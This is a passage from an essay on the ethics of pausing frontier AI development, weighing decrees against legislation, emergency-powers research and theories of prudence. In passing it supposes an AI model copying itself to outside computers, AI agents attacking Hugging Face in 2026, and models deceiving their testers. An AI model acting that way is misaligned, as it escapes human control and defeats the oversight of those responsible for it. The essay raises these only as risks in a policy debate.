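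He wants disruptive protest to push governments into giving legal authority to citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, rather than to a stronger executive. He admits that some would find the results authoritarian, and concludes that the best hope may be a politics "at once, more democratic and more authoritarian". Ellis, in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy*, also favours such assemblies and denies that the only choice is between existing democracies and dictatorship. A ZNetwork reply to Mittiga's original article blames climate failure on too little democracy. It points out that Britain's climate assembly could only make recommendations and that France's could propose laws but not pass them.

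A binding assembly would help supporters of a pause only if its members came to favour one, and nobody can assume they would. If 150 people chosen by lot imposed a pause that 58 percent of voters had rejected, the majority could object almost as strongly as it would to a decree. Everyone would have had an equal chance of being chosen for the assembly, but it would have overruled a referendum in which they all had a vote.

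In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) deny that they attacked a straw man or that they endorse existing institutions as they stand. They see the ability to change institutions as one of democracy's strengths. On the People Power Politics Podcast, Lazar rejects the parallel between emergency powers and authoritarian climate rule. She thinks such rule fails two conditions that Mittiga accepts, necessity and a reasonable chance of success. She argues that democracies could act without it, and that one country turning authoritarian might barely affect the climate unless all the others followed. Wallace adds that leaders with other priorities can borrow the language of emergency, and he cites the energy emergency that Trump declared on returning to office.

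### Whether AI leaves time to make laws

The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted governments to stop large training runs, and a legislature that shared their fears had more than three years to pass a law. By that measure AI, like climate change, has left time to legislate. But the most dangerous stage might be short. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change and may not get as long for AI.

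Amodei's 6 to 12 months is short for most legislation, though parliaments have moved faster. Germany passed its nuclear phase-out less than four months after the Fukushima accident, and Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 took six days from introduction to royal assent. By Lazar and Wallace's test, a danger six months away is a reason to recall the legislature.

Their test does allow an official to order a shutdown without a vote if engineers discover on a Friday night that a model is copying itself to outside computers, because no legislature could vote in time. The official must answer for the order afterwards. The same reasoning might justify a halt of several weeks at other laboratories that use a similar design. It would not justify a ten-year halt, because legislators could meet long before it ended.

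AI may also cause repeated sudden incidents, since the knowledge of how to build dangerous systems will not go away. Each incident could justify a short emergency, and together these emergencies might last for years. After the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, which parliament extended six times over almost two years. Elected representatives approved every extension, so France met much of what Lazar and Wallace ask for, but parliament then made several of the emergency powers permanent by writing them into ordinary law.

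A long pause enacted by ordinary statute would face the opposite problem, because any new majority could lift it. Wallace (2025), in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, summarises a point by Thea Riofrancos, another participant in the exchange, that long-term state planning may be hard to reconcile with electoral cycles. A twenty-year pause would have to survive five American presidential elections. Easy repeal is an advantage if the pause was a mistake, but it also means that a single election could end a justified pause.

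The argument that one country cannot solve the problem alone is weaker for AI than for the climate. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, but a handful of American companies build many of the most capable AI systems. An American president acting alone could therefore slow frontier development considerably, at least until foreign developers caught up. This makes it easier for an emergency order to meet the requirement of having some prospect of success.

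### What states of emergency have done to democracies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same period, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how the researchers set up the analysis.

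*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) identifies 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, based on ratings from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which draws on more than 3,000 country experts. The two researchers' comparison took account of other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

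A 75 percent increase may be small in absolute terms. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, its chance in a year under a state of emergency would be 3.5 percent. At that rate, most emergencies would pass without lasting damage, but a country that kept declaring them would face the extra risk each time.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the emergencies cause. A leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has the most to gain from declaring an emergency. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But he had been pressuring courts and journalists for years, so Turkish democracy would probably have declined somewhat anyway. A coup or a war can also weaken a democracy directly while giving its government a reason to declare an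 emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of the illness and may also make it worse.

The measurements also have problems. Experts might lower a country's rating because it declared an emergency, which would build part of the result into the data. A count of declared emergencies also leaves out abuses that occur without a declaration. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government under Narendra Modi used presidential orders in what amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

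The cause of an emergency also seems to matter. Researchers who compared emergencies by cause found harm to democratic institutions after governments declared them over armed conflict or mass protest. They found no effect for terrorist attacks, and most aspects of democracy improved after natural disasters. A runaway AI system, like an earthquake, is not a domestic opponent that the government would like to weaken. But an order against companies that had just financed the campaign against a pause would look more political.

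In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined how governments used emergency powers in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist incidents, but less likely in election years, presumably because they expected it to be unpopular. Once an emergency was in force, repression generally increased substantially and the country was more likely to suffer further attacks. The further attacks could mean that emergencies do not work, or only that governments declare them when they correctly expect more violence.

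A constitution's wording also appears to influence how governments behave. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World*, found that governments use emergency provisions more often when declaring an emergency is politically easy, and are more likely to increase repression after terrorism if the constitution gives them more discretion. This evidence is somewhat more convincing than a simple comparison of countries with and without emergencies, because leaders who inherit a permissive constitution did not choose it for the crisis at hand.

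*Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) reports that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. It also reports a result that Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected: the more advantages these provisions give the executive, the more people a natural disaster kills, after controlling for its severity. No government decides when an earthquake will strike, so scheming leaders cannot explain the result. Countries that give their executives such advantages may still differ in other ways, such as having worse hospitals or more corrupt building inspectors. Even so, the finding puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that concentrating power makes people safer, as defenders of emergency powers usually assume.

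The COVID-19 pandemic tested democratic procedure in many countries at once. On 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, under a law that also allowed prison sentences of up to five years for reporting about the disease. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* estimated that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. The institute's annual report the following year concluded that most democracies had acted responsibly, but it counted major violations of democratic standards in 9 of them and moderate violations in 23. Hungary's parliament withdrew the decree powers in June 2020 but created a new type of health emergency at the same time, and in 2022 it allowed another emergency because of the war in Ukraine.

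The danger of a pause by decree therefore depends heavily on who holds office and how healthy the democracy already is. None of these studies covers an order as narrow as switching off training chips. Such an order is much less threatening than arresting journalists, provided the president cannot use the same declaration to do both.

### Fear and hasty laws

An essay in the winter 2025 edition of New Humanist applies this worry to AI and warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny". It describes how people who regard preventing extinction as a sacred duty may stop weighing the downsides. In a moral panic, a small group can also persuade legislators to turn its fears into hasty laws that outlast the fear. Experts might then dismiss public debate and judicial review as luxuries.

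According to the essay, new laws should be open to challenge, limited and reversible. The European Union's AI Act meets these standards fairly well, since elected representatives voted for it and it concentrates on high-risk uses, but it has no firm expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider it. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes without legislation. When the essay appeared, the institutes could only make recommendations, though their influence may grow.

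Events in 2026 fit this warning only in part. Fear of AI rose sharply, but Trump settled for voluntary commitments. His administration also controlled who could use new models, which shows that a government can take discretionary power over AI without panicking about extinction. New Humanist also describes the opposite failure, in which companies lobby until the rules are too weak, and cites as examples the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the defeat of a California safety bill in 2024.

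The essay concludes that tyranny is as dangerous as catastrophe. This is hard to accept if the catastrophe is extinction and the tyranny is of a familiar kind, since Spain and Portugal recovered from decades of dictatorship. The claim is more plausible for a regime that controls the most capable AI systems, because it might no longer need soldiers' loyalty or citizens' labour, and so might never fall.

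### Whether an indefinite pause needs a police state

A legislature could also adopt a pause by a fair vote and later find that it can enforce the pause only by oppressive means. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, made this argument in 2023. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

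Barnett expected a temporary pause to become indefinite because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. If companies must supply such proof before resuming work, they may need decades. He cited Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, which became a permanent phase-out. He also argued that any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and that governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, which gain far less.

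The most important part of Barnett's argument is the falling cost of training. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. In computer vision, one estimate suggested that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every nine months. If methods kept improving at that rate for ten years, a training run that now takes 10²⁵ operations would take about 10²¹, which a single H100 chip could perform in about a month. Inspectors would then have to look for individual computers, and governments would have to stop researchers from sharing ideas. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the distrust and corruption it created could persist after the pause ended.

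Like Hodak's warning about surveillance, this is not an objection to a two-year halt. Supporters of a longer pause can also question whether methods would keep improving at the same rate. The nine-month estimate was highly uncertain and came from a period when researchers could freely test their ideas. Many methods show their benefits only in large experiments, which a pause would forbid. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also restrict supply without monitoring the public.

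Prohibitions on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children have lasted for years without a police state. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped produce gene-edited twins. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. Barnett could answer that advanced AI would be more profitable than gene-edited babies, and that the world can tolerate an occasional violation of the rules on cloning and gene editing. A ban on superintelligence might fail completely the first time someone broke it.

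The German example is also less worrying than Barnett suggests, because parliament voted for the phase-out and later parliaments could have repealed it. An indefinite pause is undemocratic only if people lose the ability to end it.

Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 made that less reassuring, because it showed that AI agents can do serious wrong however well they understand morality. But it did not make a decades-long pause easier to enforce. Legislators who vote for a pause should therefore vote on its enforcement at the same time, and say how much surveillance they would accept before letting the pause lapse.

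### Who defines the danger

Emergency rule also gives power to whoever defines the emergency. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field for letting a small group with unusual values decide what counts as an emergency. They called the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach", which mixes the study of how humanity might die out with a moral theory in which most of what matters is the vast, technologically advanced future that people could build.

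The difference affects what counts as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's influential definition, an existential risk threatens to destroy humanity or permanently cut off its potential. A healthy society that stayed at a modest level of technology forever might count as a catastrophe, though many people would be happy to live in it. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the long-term future. They also called for a more diverse field and for democratic scrutiny of its policy recommendations. They particularly worried that governments could use the field's claims to justify exceptional and dangerous measures, such as mass surveillance.

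Their criticism applies to both sides of the dispute over a pause. Some people who want to hurry towards superintelligence also appeal to a glorious future that most voters never chose. And someone can fear extinction without holding an unusual theory. Häggström, for example, bases his case on the people now alive.

Democratic scrutiny can settle how much risk people are willing to take, but people cannot find out by voting whether a model will deceive its testers. A group with unrepresentative values might still answer that question correctly. Under Cremer and Kemp's proposals, the public would at least hear the technical warning separately from the moral theory, and could accept one without the other.

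### If the procedure will fail

Suppose the test results are public and voters have rejected a pause twice. Independent experts agree that the next training run, several months away, has a one in four chance of killing everyone and so ending the democracy itself. Under Lazar and Wallace's principle, the president must keep arguing for a pause but obey the vote, because the democracy could act and has decided not to.

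Defenders of democratic procedure can reply that presidents should not trust their own predictions that the procedure will fail. Every ruler who wants more power can find a disaster that voters are ignoring. A rule against overriding votes has to work no matter who is in power, including rulers who are mistaken or lying.

A simple calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose an order against the voters' will has a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction and a 10 percent chance of producing a lasting dictatorship. The order then has better expected results only if extinction is more than ten times as bad as the dictatorship. Many people would say it is. But the 1 percent has to account for false alarms, foreign developers and the next government, which may lift the pause. A president could easily overestimate such a small chance by a factor of a hundred, and she would then get the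 answer badly wrong. The rule protects against her error, but in the rare case where she is right, following it could lead to everyone's death.

Keeping to democratic procedure doesn't guarantee that democracy will survive, either. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), another contribution to the exchange, agrees that authoritarianism is not the answer to climate change but, in Wallace's summary, adds that climate disasters and the political responses to them also seem to harm democracy. An AI disaster that killed a million people could likewise lead to emergency powers far broader than the pause voters had refused.

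The procedural view allows supporters of a pause to do more than campaign after they lose a vote. Rejecting a compulsory pause doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence, so a company may still stop voluntarily, its engineers may refuse to work on the training run, and its employees may publish evidence of danger. Protesters may also break a minor law openly and accept the punishment, to try to change the majority's mind. These actions leave the vote in force, but they won't prevent superintelligence if even one capable company carries on.

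If it does carry on, a defender of procedure can allow the president to stop the run, but then she accepts Mittiga's exception and disagrees with him only about how often it applies. If she holds instead that the president must let the run proceed, she has to explain to children and foreigners why a fair procedure in which they had no vote entitled other people to risk their lives.

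## What prudence permits and what it forbids

A president might stop a lethal training run against the voters' will, and a critic might want to deny her that power because the next president may abuse it. Both may be correct to call their position prudent, because the word has several senses. In everyday English, prudence mostly means caution. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas meant practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. Economists and many modern philosophers mean rational self-interest. These senses support some of the same limits on a pause, but they lead to quite different treatment of the people who object to it.

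### Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity

Hans Jonas, who saw some advantages in autocracy, built his ethics on caution. He wanted people to act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (Guillaume, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*). Because the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict, Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear". He thought people should imagine the worst that a technology might do and, when forecasts disagree, give more weight to the forecasts of catastrophe.

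In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas also asked when people may gamble with what belongs to others. He accepted that a little of this is unavoidable. He thought a statesman may even risk his nation's existence, but only to avert a terrible evil, not to win a great benefit, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. But he held that nobody may ever stake the existence or essence of humanity as a whole.

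A company that accepts a chance of extinction in order to cure ageing breaks this rule, however good the odds. But Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence, so building it would be an attempt to avert an evil. Jonas would have rejected this argument because humanity continues even though each person dies. His late essay *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* argues that death makes room for newcomers who see the world afresh. A forty-year-old with a fatal disease may not accept that as a good reason to delay superintelligence.

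The precautionary principle is milder than Jonas's position. In its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The European Commission added in 2000 that such measures should be proportionate, based on a comparison of costs and benefits, and open to review. For Guillaume, the main difference is that governments following the precautionary principle adjust their measures as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and treated the mere possibility of the worst as reason enough.

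Guillaume prefers Jonas's ethics because he thinks the precautionary principle is too weak for today's dangers, but he admits that the heuristics of fear can complicate democratic procedures. If the possibility of disaster is enough to justify a pause, voters have nothing left to weigh. Such a pause would also have no natural end, because nobody could show that disaster had become impossible.

### Sunstein's objection and the risk of tyranny

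Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with an untreated disease. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Both regulating and not regulating carry risks, so a rule against taking risks gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people believe it offers guidance because they notice only some of the dangers, usually the vivid ones.

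A government that followed such a rule could not permit frontier training, which might kill everyone, but it could not order a pause either. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. An exemption for national security might push the work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater danger of an AI-assisted coup. Chips and methods might keep improving while large training runs stop, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends. To enforce the pause, a government might build an apparatus of control that moves the future "in a more totalitarian direction".

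The last danger should worry a cautious person most, because a lasting tyranny may be as hard to undo as a technological disaster. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance at 5 percent that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Past totalitarian regimes fell to foreign enemies or softened when a leader died and his successors lost faith. Caplan thought that a world government would have no foreign enemies and that new technology might solve the problem of succession. Jonas's rule covers this danger too, since it forbids staking humanity's essence as well as its existence. A pause authority set up to enforce that rule could therefore break it if the authority answered to nobody and had the only advanced AI.

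Defenders of precaution have narrowed the principle in response to Sunstein. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when the threats are realistic and nobody has reliable probabilities for them. People must also care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that people could not accept.

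Frontier AI plausibly meets most of these conditions, but people who need a cure care a great deal about the possible gains. The worst outcome of the cautious option must also be tolerable. That is probably true of a two-year pause by statute, because the next legislature can repeal it, but it may not be true of an indefinite pause by decree. Gardiner's principle could therefore support the statute without supporting the decree.

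Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) offers another reply, that evidence against a precaution must be held to the same standard as evidence for it. Anyone who takes a plausible route to extinction seriously without knowing its probability must therefore take an equally plausible route to tyranny just as seriously. Sunstein himself accepted a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), provided that governments also count the costs and dangers of the precautions. His objection still defeats a general rule against taking risks, but it does not prevent a government from comparing two irreversible harms and choosing the measure that best avoids both.

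### Decree or law: an illustration

Suppose that a legislature is willing to pass a pause but needs time, and the president could order one today. A decree is better than waiting for the law only if

h × C > a × T

Here h is the added chance of catastrophe while the legislature passes the law, C is the loss from that catastrophe, a is the added chance that a decree leads to lasting tyranny, and T is the loss from that tyranny. The numbers that follow are invented.

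Let C be 1 and T be 0.25, so that lasting tyranny is a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, and let a be 5 percent. The right side is then 0.0125. If h is 1 percent, the left side is 0.01 and the president should wait for the law. If h is 2 percent, the left side is 0.02 and the decree is better. The two options are equal when h is 1.25 percent.

The probability h covers only the weeks that the legislature needs, and only catastrophes that a decree would prevent, so these small values can't be compared directly with Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. Suppose someone expects a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and the legislature needs two months. Then h is about 0.5 percent and the decree fails the test. If the same 25 percent falls entirely within the next year, h is about 4.7 percent and the decree passes. But if the legislature could act in six days, as Britain's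 did in 2020, h would be about 0.5 percent again. A president whose legislature can act quickly therefore rarely has a good case for a decree.

T is just as open to dispute. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. With T at 2, the decree would need an h above 10 percent. A decree that lapsed after two weeks unless the legislature approved it would be less dangerous. If that limit cut a to 0.5 percent, with T back at 0.25, an h of just over 0.1 percent would be enough.

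Like the standard risk analysis that Hansson criticized, the comparison adds up expected losses without accounting for who bears them. It also relies on numbers that the president would choose herself, and it assumes that the legislature wants a pause. If legislators or voters have refused one, the decree overrides their decision instead of anticipating it, and the danger to democracy is presumably greater.

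### Practical wisdom and the duty to take counsel

No formula can supply the judgement needed to choose those numbers. Aristotle called this judgement *phronesis*, which Latin writers translated as *prudentia*. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes it as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for people and to act accordingly. Because it concerns particular cases, which people come to understand through experience, he thought a young person could excel at geometry but still lack prudence. He also cites a saying of his time that one should deliberate slowly and carry out the decision quickly.

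Aristotle saw that a law covers what usually happens, so some situations need a decree that fits the case. He was contrasting a general rule with a particular decision, and both could come from a vote. In Athens the citizens' assembly voted on decrees, so his argument does not by itself support letting the president decide alone.

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas develops Aristotle's account of prudence and divides it into taking counsel, judging what one has learned, and giving the command. Nobody can survey the endless variety of circumstances alone, so a prudent ruler has to be willing to learn from others. Aquinas considers it a vice to rush into a decision without taking counsel. He also condemns craftiness, the use of deceit even for a good end, which rules out the useful lie that Jonas considered.

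One of Aquinas's examples resembles the dispute over decrees. A besieged city has a law that its gates must stay shut, but the enemy is chasing some of the city's own defenders towards them. Aquinas thinks the guards may open the gates, because the lawgiver would have wanted it, but only if the danger is too sudden for them to ask those in authority. By this reasoning too, an official may shut down an escaping model before the legislature can meet, but may do no more. The example gives little support to a decree by a president who has lost a referendum, because she already knows what the voters want, while the guards have to make a reasonable guess about what the lawgivers would have wanted.

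A government that took this view of prudence would have to hear the laboratories and the patients before it stopped the work, but it would not need their agreement. It would also have to adjust the pause as circumstances changed. Bostrom gives some mathematical support for this in a model where developers run safety tests while they wait. The best plan has no fixed launch date and depends on the test results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. A pause of exactly two years, whatever anyone discovers, would be less prudent than one that officials could shorten or legislators could renew.

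Practical wisdom comes from experience, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. Engineers know the most about current models, but they have never controlled a machine smarter than themselves, and politicians have experience only of other kinds of emergency. This lack of experience favours small steps that people can learn from and reverse. It counts against both leaping to superintelligence and setting up a permanent global ban at the first attempt.

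### Self-interest and the people a pause makes worse off

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive moral rules from self-interest alone. Suppose two AI laboratories would both be safer if both slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does. If each pursues only its own gain, both will race. Gauthier argues that rational people would instead become "constrained maximizers", who keep a fair agreement with anyone they expect to keep it too. This requires judging who will keep the agreement, which is hard for AI companies because they cannot see what their rivals are training. Self-interest therefore gives them a reason to want a law with inspections. A laboratory that would gladly stop if all the others did loses little when the law stops everyone.

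Gauthier also thought that bargaining has to start from a fair position, in which people may not count as their own anything they gained by making others worse off. A laboratory therefore could not demand compensation for profits it could earn only by endangering everybody else. But a dying patient who opposes the pause can appeal to the same principle. He might get a cure if nobody enforced a pause, so those who enforce it make him worse off. Under Gauthier's theory, he has no reason to accept this unless they offer him something in return, such as a large programme of medical research. The unborn are in a weaker position still because they have nothing to bargain with, and Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual benefit leaves them out.

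Bostrom has calculated how much delay would be best for people alive today. His simplest model assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 percent.

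A more realistic model lets developers wait while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting also has a price, because about 2.5 percent of people die in each year of delay under the model's assumptions. These are the delays that maximise life expectancy, as Bostrom calculates them:

| Yearly cut in the risk from safety research | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
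|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety research can make waiting pointless. If it removes only a hundredth of a 50 percent risk each year, the share of people who die during a year of waiting is larger than the reduction in risk. Fast research shortens the best delay, because the risk soon becomes small.

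Bostrom then allows that people may care less about distant years, expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, and value extra years less the more of them they have. On these assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should wait 8.4 years and then launch. The launch would still have a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone, and Jonas's rule would forbid it even at a thousandth of that risk.

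In another version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system and can experiment on it. A pause at that stage is worth more than an earlier one, and the best length is often a few months to a few years. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this strategy of reaching a finished system quickly and then pausing.

Even on this view, no single delay suits everyone. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A majority of healthy voters could prudently choose a pause that deprives a sick minority of their last chance, and an ageing electorate could prudently choose a gamble that is bad for its children. Bostrom also notes that if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, they may keep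 postponing the launch.

In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Suppose all other dangers give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. Someone who cares only about the species should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work improves its odds by more than that. But someone who cares only about herself, and has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, would need safety work to progress about 25 times as fast to justify the same wait.

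### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström wants most of the world's population to consent first. He also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want, such as a future for humanity after their own death. Bostrom says his paper does not imply any particular policy. Häggström regards Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work as an evasion since, in his view, an author is responsible for which calculation he publishes first.

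In the comments on the online version, one critic argued that Bostrom's assumptions determine the answer, because almost any gamble is worthwhile if only living people's welfare counts and only AI can give them centuries of life. The critic added that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life, which suggests that they care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and the critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom also defended the paper by saying that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it.

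The simplest model also handles fairness poorly. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every hundred and give the other four 1,400 years each would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Few people would call that launch prudent for the 96. Bostrom later considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, but that would not give anyone a right to refuse the gamble.

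The central claim is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In one copy of the paper, it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In another, it is only "plausible", though both copies are labelled version 1.0. The result depends on the assumption that superintelligence would nearly eliminate death from disease. If it did not, a pause would harm patients much less.

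### How strong the evidence must be

These calculations all need an estimate of the danger, and published estimates differ widely. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined how academic papers support their claims about existential risk from AI. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024, found 233 papers, and read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the topic. One of the 81 concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another speculates that software agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

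Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans, and that a considerable number assume machines will become conscious without showing how. Many include probability calculations, which the reviewers think give guesses an air of objectivity. The same complaint applies to the illustration of decree and law above. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. The reviewers conclude that the scenarios in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

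That verdict is a better reason to distrust precise figures than to dismiss the danger, since a conclusion can be true even when an argument for it is bad. The review covers only English-language papers from two databases, which leave out much of the debate about AI safety. Its search also ended almost two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that developers can lose control of their agents, though not that extinction is likely. Such evidence is more useful than speculation about machine consciousness.

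Surveys don't settle the matter either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent, but only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while people with a strong record of forecasting gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. These estimates predate the incidents of 2026, and such forecasts can change quickly. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2061, but those surveyed in 2023 expected it by 2047.

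One paper in the review, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that runaway machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. But the claim that a company can safely control a machine much smarter than its engineers is also extraordinary. If only one side has to meet this standard, the other wins by default when the evidence is poor.

A better approach is to ask for stronger evidence when a measure is more coercive and harder to reverse. A legislature could reasonably pass a short pause at a high threshold based on documented failures and serious disagreement among experts. A decree needs more evidence because the case for it depends on what will happen within weeks. The president should have recent test results on a particular system, checked by people who don't answer to her. An indefinite ban needs evidence that nobody is likely to find a safe method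 within any reasonable time. A general estimate of a 5 percent risk by the end of the century would help justify the short pause but would hardly support the decree.

People who accept this can still disagree about when to pause. Bostrom favours a late pause, when researchers have the dangerous system in front of them. Pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept the next pause. It may also use up a lead over competitors that would have been more valuable later.

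Supporters of an early pause reply that governments cannot impose one at the last moment, because legislators need time to agree and inspectors need time to learn their work, while laboratories continue developing models. By the time everyone is sure that a model is dangerous, it may be too late to contain it. A first pause would also give governments practice and show the public that a pause is possible. Opponents point to the COVID-19 pandemic, which taught scientists a great deal but left many people hostile to restrictions. The comparison is imperfect, because a pause in training would disrupt daily life much less than lockdowns did.

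Bostrom's case for waiting depends on somebody recognising the critical stage and being able to stop there, while the case for an early pause depends on a government being able to lift it when the evidence is reassuring, and both are doubtful. A government could prepare the inspections and legal powers now, which would make a late pause possible without requiring an early one. An early pause would rest on weaker evidence, so it should be short.

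### What the three ideas share and where they differ

Each of these ideas gives a government reasons to limit how long a pause lasts and to review it. A cautious government should fear that a temporary power will become permanent, and a wise one would expect circumstances to change. Self-interested citizens would want a review because more patients die waiting the longer a pause lasts.

The government should also tell the truth about its evidence. Practical wisdom depends on good advice, which deception corrupts. Self-interested people have no reason to keep an agreement they made on false information. And a cautious government needs people to believe its next warning, which they are less likely to do if it has misled them before.

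A pause should also cover the government's own AI projects. Exempting them would increase the danger of tyranny, and self-interested citizens would not willingly give up a source of power that their government keeps.

These ideas of prudence differ most over how much risk is acceptable and whose interests count. For the sake of future generations, Jonas would forbid even a small chance of extinction, whereas on Bostrom's assumptions self-interest could favour a launch despite a very high risk of catastrophe. Practical wisdom has no numerical limit on risk. People must judge after consulting others, and they may still get it wrong.

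They also disagree about the patient who objects to the pause. Jonas's rule binds him even if he will die as a result, because his cure is a benefit and he may not risk humanity's existence for it. A wise government would hear him and look for an exemption that might save him, such as permission for a narrow medical system. If it found none, it would still expect him to obey. Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to obey unless the others compensate him enough, which may be impossible for a man who will die before the pause ends.

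If 58 percent of voters reject a pause, Jonas's rule implies that they had no right to take the gamble. But the president cannot safely stop them under that rule, because her decree may put humanity's essence at stake. Aquinas's guards could act on their own only until they had time to ask those in authority, and in a democracy the voters are that authority and have already answered. Self-interest supports the majority's choice if those voters are right about their own prospects, but it gives the other 42 percent no reason to accept the gamble if they expect to lose by it.

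## Whether a pause may be imposed on states that refuse it

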